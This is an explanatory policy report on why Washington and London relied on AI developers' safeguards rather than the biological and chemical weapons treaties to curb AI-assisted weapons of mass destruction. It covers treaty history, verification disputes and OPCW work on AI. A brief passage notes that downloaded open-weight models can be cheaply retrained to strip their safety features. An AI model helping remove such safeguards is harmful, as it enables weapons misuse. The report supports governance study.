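# Why Western governments relied on AI developers' safeguards against weapons of mass destruction

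## The two routes open to governments

Weapons of mass destruction are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For half a century, governments have tried to limit biological and chemical weapons largely through treaties. Member states renounce biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. CWC members also run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague which implements the treaty.

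By 2023, general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could provide enough information about biology and chemistry that officials asked whether one could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. The United States and the United Kingdom could have addressed that question through existing treaties or tried to negotiate a new one, but they turned mostly to the companies that build the models.

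### What officials feared

The clearest American statement of the fear is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The term covers large models, trained on broad data, whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security. The order's first example of such a risk is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, so the definition depends on what the model could do for someone who got past them.

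British officials were also concerned about non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as a terrorist cell, who act without a government's authority. The *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), written ahead of the meeting the UK hosted at Bletchley Park that November, called on countries to combat misuse by such actors and listed biological attack first among its examples of misuse.

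This fear was more about the next few years than about the models of the day. In the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the same summit, officials expected frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers. But they judged that existing systems had so far had a limited effect on biological and chemical security, and said nobody yet knew whether a model added anything to an ordinary web search, because no study had controlled for web search. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) say that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for these attackers.

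In 2023, officials had no measure of uplift, which is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with an AI model, compared with the same person using other available sources. Researchers have since tried to measure it, with mixed results. They usually use harmless stand-in tasks, since the real ones are dangerous and may be illegal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory work. It also cites a 2026 study in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on tasks done entirely at a computer. The models tested therefore seem to help much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, but newer models have already overtaken them.

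Developers acted before the question was settled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. This fell short of proof of danger, but it was enough for the industry to adopt the officials' scenario as a working assumption.

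### Why nuclear weapons figure less

Nuclear weapons are on the same official lists, but developers have discussed them less, mainly because the materials are hard to get. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that a terrorist group might manage to build a crude device from information that is already public. But the group would lack fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and states keep most of that behind armed guards and fortified barriers. A chatbot that explains bomb physics therefore removes only a lesser obstacle.

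The concern therefore shifts to theft and sabotage. A model might piece together scattered public documents about a nuclear site and help an intruder plan. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, suggests that focusing on the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites may be better than focusing on the information models contain. These two publications both grew out of workshops that the Forum funded, so they are not independent, but the point about material long predates the AI debate.

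Secrecy probably plays a part too. Much of the information a company would need to test a model's nuclear knowledge is classified, and Lackner and Kara suggest that this has discouraged developers from trying. If so, the attention each weapon receives depends on how easily a company can work on it as well as how dangerous it is.

Biology has no comparable stockpile to guard. Pathogens occur in nature, and much of the equipment has everyday uses. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that restrictions even on breweries were considered in earlier control efforts. Because the materials and equipment are so ordinary, keeping biological weapons rare depends more on limiting the spread of know-how, which language models supply.

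### Treaties and company safeguards side by side

In the treaty route, states accept obligations to one another to curb weapons. This works best with verification, in which states check each other's compliance through procedures like declarations and inspections. The other route relies on developer safeguards, the measures an AI company applies to its own models to prevent misuse, such as testing, filters, limits on access and security against theft.

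| | BWC | CWC | Developer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Member states | Member states | The company that builds the model |
| What the rules cover | Biological weapons, from development to transfer | Chemical weapons, plus certain industrial chemicals above set amounts | A model's answers, and who may use the model |
| Who checks | Other states; there is no inspectorate | OPCW inspectors | The company, with some outside testers |
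| What follows a breach | Consultation, then a complaint to the UN Security Council | Requests for clarification, a challenge inspection, collective action by members | Mostly whatever the company decides |

A treaty can restrain an amateur in a home laboratory only through that person's government. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, each state promises under Article III not to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Under Article IV, it must take whatever national measures it needs to prevent such weapons on its own territory. A government could plausibly count a law on AI developers as one of those measures. The convention therefore doesn't obstruct such a law, but its members have never agreed on what one should contain.

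Members of the CWC have more obligations. The OPCW requires each of them to pass laws that carry out the treaty and to set up a national authority as its contact point, and it names terrorism as a reason this work has become more important. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority (NACWC), describes how compliance is checked. States declare their holdings of particular chemicals above threshold amounts, and inspectors routinely visit the declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspectors come from many countries but work as international civil servants, with no duty to their own governments.

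These arms control regimes cover chemicals, industrial plants and weapons, but not language models. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW, despite having 193 member states, cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests or consult anyone before releasing a model.

On the developer route, the closest equivalent to a treaty text is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a company sets capability thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches them. The thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one. A model crosses it if its step-by-step coaching, as good as an expert's, would let someone with no background in the subject reliably make and use a CBRN weapon, and if that person could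 not have got as far with public research and other tools. The threshold is therefore defined by uplift to non-experts, which was also the White House's concern.

The safeguards work on the conversation between user and model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier, which is a separate model, screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Both depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers, where it can monitor users and cut them off. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives up that control. The UK's 2023 discussion paper warned that users could cheaply retrain such a model to remove its safety features, and that private misuse would probably go unnoticed.

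Sofi compares the weapons specialists whom AI companies now hire to a treaty body's verification officers. The comparison fits their expertise but not their position, because a company's specialist tests the employer's own product and answers to a board that has to consider competitors.

A company can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a state can leave a treaty. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed from its framework a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a threshold. It needed nobody's consent to do this. Sofi reports that the company argued such commitments do not work when competitors make no equivalent ones. A state can also leave the BWC or the CWC, but it must give the other members its reasons and about three months' notice. Some jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of developers'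 frameworks into legal duties, but Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most such risk management was still voluntary.

### What "relied on" means

The claim that Washington and London relied on developers is fairly narrow. Both governments stayed in the two treaties, kept export controls on sensitive goods, and encouraged DNA-order screening, in which firms that make DNA on request check the sequence and the customer. That screening has gaps. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 Harvard report, notes that American rules improve it for federally funded research but do not bind the whole private market.

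The two governments also took on some of the technical work themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the US Department of Energy to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical hazards in what models produce, and to develop guardrails against them. Both governments also used diplomacy. The order said the US would promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", and the Bletchley summit led to a shared scientific report that experts from more than 30 countries now help to guide.

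Neither government obtained an obligation between states about what an AI model may help a person do, or made that its main aim. The new measures aimed at the models themselves depended on the developers, who tested the models, trained them to refuse dangerous requests and decided when to release them. Officials set expectations and sometimes tested the models alongside the companies. In this report, "relied on" refers to that division of labour.

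In July 2023 leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety pledges. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November, when the UK also launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to test advanced models. In May 2024, the month of a second summit in Seoul, 26 nations agreed to work on risk thresholds for AI that could help create biological weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added protection against weapons misuse, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The OPCW published a report on AI in March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos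 Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concentrates on cyber risk and invites companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the order as broadly continuing the earlier, largely voluntary approach. On 7 December 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged BWC members meeting in Geneva to strengthen their treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

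### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Officials gave some reasons for this choice at the time, and analysts have suggested others since. In Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration wrote that the "rapid speed" of AI progress compelled the United States to lead, and that it wanted to address the risks without unduly reducing the benefits. Among the analysts, Lewis argues that an agreement on AI and biological weapons is out of reach because the major powers do not share a perception of the threat and have little interest in formal agreements. That is a judgement from August 2026 about what is feasible now. Officials may have thought the same in 2023, but Lewis's argument is not evidence that they did.

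The reasons governments stated need careful reading. A signed executive order commits a government in a way that a background paper does not. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper, for example, carries a notice that it "does not represent government policy", and the Bletchley chairs' summaries carry a similar disclaimer. Officials also seldom explain why they reject an option. If a document about company testing never mentions treaties, its drafters may have rejected the idea or may not have thought of it.

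A proposed reason can be checked by asking whether someone in government gave it at the time, and whether it fits cases other than the one that suggested it. The second check counts against the common explanation that governments turned to companies because the BWC has no means of verification. If that were the whole reason, they should have handled chemical weapons differently, since the CWC has inspectors and near-universal membership. But the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 advice on AI dealt with chemical and biological threats together, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* traces that advice back to the companies' promises of the year before. A reason that fails the second check can explain the biological case at most, and one that passes both may still have carried little weight with the people who made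 the decision.

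## Why the Biological Weapons Convention offered little to build on

The BWC has only 15 articles. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fluegel (2025) compares it to a gentleman's agreement. The comparison fits most of its procedures, which depend on members volunteering information or accusing one another. These weaknesses predate concern about AI by decades. The United States also did much to preserve them, which complicates any claim that it turned to AI companies because the treaty was weak.

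### The treaty's working parts

Article I bans biological materials according to their purpose rather than by listing forbidden germs. Members may not develop, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful work cannot justify, or the weapons to deliver them. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. The ban covers a virus designed with AI just as it covers a natural one. But a language model is neither an agent nor a means of delivery, and its developer usually builds it for general use. If an attacker gets help from it, the hostile purpose is the attacker's, so it would be hard to call the model's release a breach of Article I.

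Article IV, which covers prevention within each country, comes closer. Donald Mahley, then the chief US negotiator on the subject, described it as a duty to create domestic structures that punish offenders, in remarks published by the State Department's International Information Programs (2001). But nobody is responsible for checking the resulting laws. In 2002, 27 years after the treaty took effect, the British government was still urging members without a criminal law against biological weapons to pass one, according to the Acronym Institute's *UK Green Paper on BWC, April 29* (2002). Such a law applies to a person who misuses an AI model, but each government decides whether the developer must test the model beforehand.

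Members also exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Fluegel describes these as voluntary. The reports concern places where people handle organisms, so a company that trains AI models in a data centre would have little to report.

A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Under Article VI, the complaint should include all possible evidence, and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But five countries, including the United States, Russia and China, can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate. Complaints can also only be made against member states, so the procedure can't be used against a terrorist cell with a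 chatbot or the company that made the chatbot.

No agency oversees these provisions. The treaty has only an Implementation Support Unit, a small secretariat in Geneva that circulates documents and helps experts from poorer countries attend meetings. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, credits an intern who edited the live draft on screen with keeping the December 2025 talks moving. In his December 2026 message, reported by The Brussels Times, Guterres pointed out that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science. In 2023, the convention had no experts of its own whom a government could ask whether GPT-4 made it any easier for a novice to make a biological weapon.

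The convention's members decide by consensus, so one delegation can block a text that all the others accept. Since 2022 Russia has objected to the rules on how observers take part in the annual meetings, and those meetings have done little beyond scheduling later ones. Full review conferences are held about every five years. Any rule on AI, and each later revision of it, would have to go through this procedure.

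### What an unverified ban missed

The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were the BWC's depositaries, the states formally responsible for looking after the treaty. While a member, the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

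In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Convention gave them no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation by the Security Council. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

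Inspectors with a right of entry would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide, but Biopreparat had civilian cover, and much of what an inspector saw there could have passed for vaccine or drug production. The Soviet case is also an imperfect guide to the danger officials had in mind in 2023. The Soviet programme needed buildings and a large staff, any of whom might defect. Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot's help may leave few traces beyond the developer's own logs, which no BWC inspector would have had a right to read.

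### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

Members tried to fill the gap after the Cold War. In 1994 a special conference gave the Ad Hoc Group a mandate to draft measures to strengthen the treaty, possibly including verification. Negotiations began in 1995 and produced a 343-page text full of disputed wording in brackets. In March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a 218-page compromise. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper on the group's future, identifies the compromise's central element as a system of declarations, on-site visits and challenge investigations. States would declare relevant facilities, staff of a new international organisation would visit some of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspected breach.

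The group met on 23 July for its last planned session. In *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, Rissanen (2001) counted some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, that were ready to finish the negotiations on the basis of Tóth's text. Even Iran and Cuba, long reluctant, had softened their positions. Some diplomats suspected that a few of these endorsements were easy to give because everyone expected Washington to reject the draft. On 25 July Mahley rejected it, saying that no changes could make it acceptable.

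International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) gives the American statement in full. Its main argument was that negotiators had borrowed a model from chemical weapons that does not fit biology. The plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and recognisable, so states can list them all and inspectors can visit each one. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. The draft protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would see only a random selection of those. Most visits would take place in countries unlikely to cheat, because they had most of the world's biotechnology. Mahley said this would deter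 no one, "even a non-state actor". American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not yield reliable information.

The statement then described the harm the visits might do. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Declarations broad enough to cover all such work would expose American defences, while narrower ones would make it easier for a cheating state to hide prohibited work. Visits could also expose companies' secrets, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A firm that used the draft's protections to keep inspectors from seeing this information might attract suspicion.

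Mahley also had political objections. The Senate would have to approve a protocol, and the administration believed the text did not meet the conditions for approval. Some delegations also wanted separate export controls to end once the protocol took effect. The United States regarded those controls as a working tool against proliferation and refused to give them up.

Most other governments saw value in an imperfect check. Rissanen reports that Australia replied that absolute verification was impossible, but the protocol would still make cheating harder and already contained protections for business secrets. Brazil answered that no treaty could be foolproof. The European Union, which then included Britain, did not accept that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

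Some Americans dissented too. Two weeks before the rejection, James Leonard, a former American arms control negotiator, told a House subcommittee that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still improve American security (International Information Programs, 2001). The Arms Control Association published an article warning that rejecting it would be "a stunning mistake".

The most detailed rebuttal came from Britain, where *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American reasons illogical. Pearson, Dando and Sims saw the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls, protection against attack and a firm response to any use. They argued that no measure would be enough alone, but each would strengthen the others.

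Counting facilities cannot settle this dispute, because even an incomplete list can make cheating harder. The American figures are strong evidence that the visits could not provide certainty, but weaker evidence that they could not deter cheating. A government could worry about secrets even if it thought the visits would work.

Pearson and colleagues also doubted that the objections were as old as Mahley claimed. In 1996 President Clinton had asked for on-site investigations and wanted the work finished by 1998. The United States had submitted about 16 of the group's 450 or so working papers, against Britain's 44. The American papers mostly proposed wording for investigations, visits and declarations, with little sign that the government rejected the whole approach. One of the arguments was older, though, since Mahley (1994), in *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley*, had told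 the special conference that compliance measures must suit the particular weapon.

The other countries could in principle have continued without the United States. Guthrie recalls that several delegates wanted to, and blames the consensus rule for stopping them. Rissanen's account from the time suggests that the rule was only part of the problem. Many diplomats said in private that a protocol would mean little without the United States, which had the biggest biotechnology industry. They also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would leave the protocol's supporters to check each other's compliance. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without an agreed report. That December, the United States tried to end the group's mandate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that most members reacted with shock and anger, and that they adjourned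 the review conference partly to keep open the option of further negotiations.

Britain had put more work into the draft than its ally had, and Foreign Secretary Jack Straw told Parliament in April 2002 that ministers were disappointed by its failure "despite all our efforts", according to Hansard (2002). The Acronym Institute (2002) described the Green Paper he published that day as a road map that bypassed the protocol. The paper suggested investigations of suspected breaches, voluntary visits to laboratories, a new convention on the physical security of dangerous pathogens, and codes of conduct for scientists. It also proposed a scientific panel that would meet every year or two to assess what new technology meant for the treaty. Treaty members were still negotiating a similar body in 2026.

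### The attempt at repair since 2022

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include scientific developments, national laws, and compliance and verification. The conference also asked the group to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to promote international cooperation and assistance. Negotiators treat the two mechanisms as a pair and have kept their draft texts parallel.

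The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped the group would finish its draft in December 2025, but by the end of that month's week of meetings it had reached only page 21 of 29. Guthrie writes that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

The group met again from 9 to 13 February 2026. By then the chair was seeking formal agreement on paragraphs that delegates had settled informally, before turning to harder ones. Informal consultations continued about once a month until August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the draft by that point and identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected at recent sessions.

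Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that a gap might open between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse. Delegates then failed to agree on the first paragraph they had already accepted informally, and on several others. Meyer adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

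The United States caused some of the difficulty. Its delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. They also resisted letting donors other than member states, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation, and Guthrie thought this looked like a change of policy. Other disputes were much older. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or materials, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon.

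By the end of the week, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), including almost all of the list of subjects that future verification talks might cover. The percentage overstates the progress, because the chair had set aside some of the most contentious questions, such as whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus. Agreement on a paragraph also binds no one until members accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that the process could implode. Some delegates had begun to talk privately of moving the effort to another forum.

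The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to agree a report for the 2027 review conference. Guterres asked members to reach consensus that week and put the result into effect without delay, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if the session fully succeeded, it would lead to more talks on verification, because the draft discussed in December 2025 would create another working group to develop measures, which might or might not become legally binding. Meyer had warned in August that some decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless members arranged for the 2027 conference to carry them out at once.

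### President Trump's AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal surprised most people who follow the treaty, because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years. Russia called the idea brilliant. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on it, and the White House published no plan for it.

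Fluegel, writing in early December, thought members should treat the remark as a political opportunity. AI might help states compile their yearly reports or search public information for hints of a secret programme, though it would not solve the basic problem that the same equipment and processes can be used for medicine or weapons. Offering such tools to poorer countries could also appeal to an administration keen to export American AI. Fluegel warned that the opportunity was already fading because no one had followed up.

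The follow-up was a lunchtime side event on 15 December, during the members' meeting. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, found very little in it. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might improve reporting, detect outbreaks early and help screen DNA orders. DiNanno also said AI might one day support verification, but did not mention AI when calling for new thinking on verification at the end of the address. The United States had submitted no working paper on the proposal to that month's talks, and the officials at the event avoided questions about how such a system would work or why anyone would trust it.

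The Trench's judgement has held up better than Fluegel's hope of an opening, given that the United States objected in August 2026 to the words "legally-binding". But Fluegel had made that hope conditional on quick action, and little followed. Even if adopted, the proposal would not have addressed the danger that led governments to turn to AI companies. It would have used AI to check what states do in their laboratories, and it contained no rule about what an AI model may help someone do.

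### How much the treaty's weakness explains

A government that wanted safeguards on AI models within months had good reason not to wait for the BWC. The convention's ban did not clearly cover AI models, it had no staff who could test them, and a single delegation could hold up any change. This part of the explanation is sound, whether or not officials had it in mind in 2023.

This explanation accounts less well for American motives, because the United States helped to make the treaty weak. It may have turned to companies because there were no international inspectors, but in 2001 it had rejected the main plan to create them. Its reasons for rejecting the plan may explain more. They included distrust of inspections, protection of military and commercial secrets, and the difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate. A government with those concerns might prefer to deal with companies even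 if the BWC were stronger. But a different administration rejected the plan, 22 years before the Biden order, and a similarity between the two choices doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Britain, by contrast, had worked hard for the protocol, so the treaty's weakness was more a constraint on it than a result of its own preferences. Even so, it took much the same approach as the United States in 2023.

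Nobody can say how a working protocol would have dealt with AI. The 2001 draft concerned biological facilities, and its inspectors would have had no authority over a software company. A permanent organisation might still have employed scientists who could study the question, and given governments somewhere to compare findings. The lack of such a body weakened the case for the treaty route in 2023, but it was also a reason to create one. The working group already existed, and its topics included scientific developments. Governments could have asked companies to test their models that year while also pressing for a stronger convention.

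The BWC also has a better record than its procedures would suggest. Guthrie points out that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 189 member states, up from 143 in 2001, and says the treaty has established a strong norm against these weapons. The norm's effect is hard to measure. Armies may also have avoided germs because germs act slowly and are difficult to control, and the norm did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them as weapons. Still, few governments today would openly defend having such weapons, which gives the convention a political force that its procedures lack. That force acts mainly on states. Someone who means to kill people with a disease is unlikely to care that 189 governments have renounced biological weapons, and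 has to be stopped by national law, by the difficulty of the work, or by whoever controls access to the help they need.

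## Chemical weapons as a test of the weak-treaty explanation

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a test of the view that governments turned to AI companies because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was weak. The CWC has most of what the BWC lacks, including inspectors, a permanent technical staff and a standing board of scientific advisers. Yet since 2023 the US and British governments have handled AI's chemical and biological risks together, mostly through the companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the CWC, has studied AI's chemical risks but has had no part in deciding what information AI models may give users.

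### How the OPCW checks the chemical ban

The chemical ban, like the biological one, depends on purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students, explains that any chemical intended for use in a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the treaty also includes three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must account for.

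Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, including some ingredients of known agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

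Article VI obliges every member to declare the relevant chemicals and facilities each year. The declarations cover plans as well as past activity. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), for example, also deals with forecasts for 2026. The threshold for declaration is higher for more ordinary chemicals. A plant site must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Members also list large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

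In routine inspections, inspectors check whether a plant matches what its government declared. Britain's yearly declaration is compiled by a national authority within the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and most of the declared industrial sites are then eligible for inspection. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections worldwide in each of 2024 and 2025, well over half of them at plants making chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules. Member states have since agreed to return to the usual 241 in 2027.

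A member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused government must accept it and cooperate fully, according to Singapore Customs. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so no single country can veto an inspection, as can happen under the BWC. But no member requested one in the treaty's first two decades, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years.

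The CWC's best-known power has mostly been a threat, and its practical achievements came from declarations and routine work. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, some 72,000 tonnes. It did not stop Syria from hiding part of its arsenal, and Britain and the United States accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The comparison is useful because the CWC's system is still far stronger than the BWC's.

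### Why inspections do not reach a model's advice

An inspector can take a sample or check a factory's stock records. A company that trains language models has no scheduled chemicals to declare, and a chemist could not learn from anything in its data centre whether the model had helped someone plan an attack. The declaration thresholds also suit industrial production by a state, and someone working alone could stay far below them.

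The treaty applies to individuals through their governments. Members promise not to help anyone make chemical weapons, and they must prohibit people on their territory from doing what the treaty forbids to states. The OPCW has treated terrorism as part of its work since December 2001, when its Executive Council decided that full implementation of the treaty is "in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". It still holds that position (OPCW, 2026). As with the BWC, a government could cite these duties to justify a law on AI developers, but the treaty doesn't specify what the law should require and gives OPCW inspectors no right to examine a model.

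Members can update the schedules, but they took 20 months to add the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1 after the poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018. Creating a new kind of duty is much harder. An obligation to test AI models would probably need a formal amendment, which fails if any member votes against it.

AI may also make the existing checks less informative, a problem the OPCW's scientific advisers took up in their March 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. Making a highly toxic chemical used to require long practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment, but software can now supply some of the planning. Automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet could in principle let someone design an experiment in one place and have it run in another. In such cases, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture",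 and the first sign of trouble might be an odd pattern of requests to an online service.

The company that runs the service holds the records of those requests, and inspectors could not get them by visiting chemical plants. Governments therefore have a reason to involve developers no matter how good the treaty's inspectors are.

### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW had discussed AI for several years before 2023. Its Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012 and discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. The board's 2018 report to member states included a section on big data and AI and recommended continued study. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model, when set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The board held a two-day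 workshop on AI in chemistry that June, and in February 2023 it advised the OPCW to monitor the field closely for risks and opportunities.

A government that wanted international chemical expertise on AI could therefore have consulted the OPCW eight months before the Bletchley summit. It would have found more chemists than AI specialists there. In 2026 the OPCW's advisers were still urging the organisation to hire data scientists and software engineers.

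The OPCW's work on AI picked up in 2024. In April the Director-General, Fernando Arias, convened ten outside experts for two days. AiXist (2025), an NGO consortium that wants CWC members to act on AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat, which drew 190 participants from 46 member states and from industry, universities and other organisations. An AI Research Challenge funded four projects, including one at Britain's defence laboratory on tracing the chemical signatures of warfare agents.

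The most substantial step was a temporary working group of 15 experts, which ran from January to December 2025. It met three times, heard 26 presentations, and made 16 recommendations in its March 2026 report. The group found that AI tools can make it technically easier to plan a chemical synthesis, and that some vendors offer such tools with little or no check on who uses them.

Eight of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as software to process declarations, simulations for training inspectors and a secure chatbot for staff. The recommendations on misuse are modest. Under them, the OPCW would keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, make those companies aware of the treaty, build partnerships with AI developers, and work with member states on a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI. None of the recommendations would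 require a developer to test a model or show anyone the results.

The experts explained that governing the misuse of AI lies outside the OPCW's mandate, though they thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards and should take part in wider talks. They named UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum as bodies already working on AI security. They based their warning signs partly on draft guidance that the US AI Safety Institute had written for developers. So by 2026 the treaty body was borrowing from the approach that relied on developers, which had moved faster.

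### What the United States and Britain asked of it

American officials knew the danger was chemical as well as biological. In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the State Department released a report in which its International Security Advisory Board warned that AI was likely to lower the barriers to both kinds of weapon, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). The board advises on arms control, so the warning reached the part of the government that deals with treaties.

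Washington did help pay for the OPCW's working group on AI, along with the European Union. The United States (2024) told the Executive Council that it had also spent more than $140 million since 2022 on helping countries carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

But US speeches to the OPCW dealt with other matters. In 2025, Ambassador Nicole Shampaine spoke to the Council about Syria, Russia, Sudan and Iran. She also described a workshop with Argentina that had trained 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries to handle chemical attacks by non-state actors, including a simulated terrorist plot. This was close to the scenario that worried AI officials, yet she did not mention AI. The omission is odder in an address that the United States (2025) prepared for the UN's disarmament committee that October. It called for AI tools to strengthen enforcement of the BWC, then discussed chemical weapons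 without mentioning AI, although the CWC, unlike the BWC, has inspectors who could use such tools.

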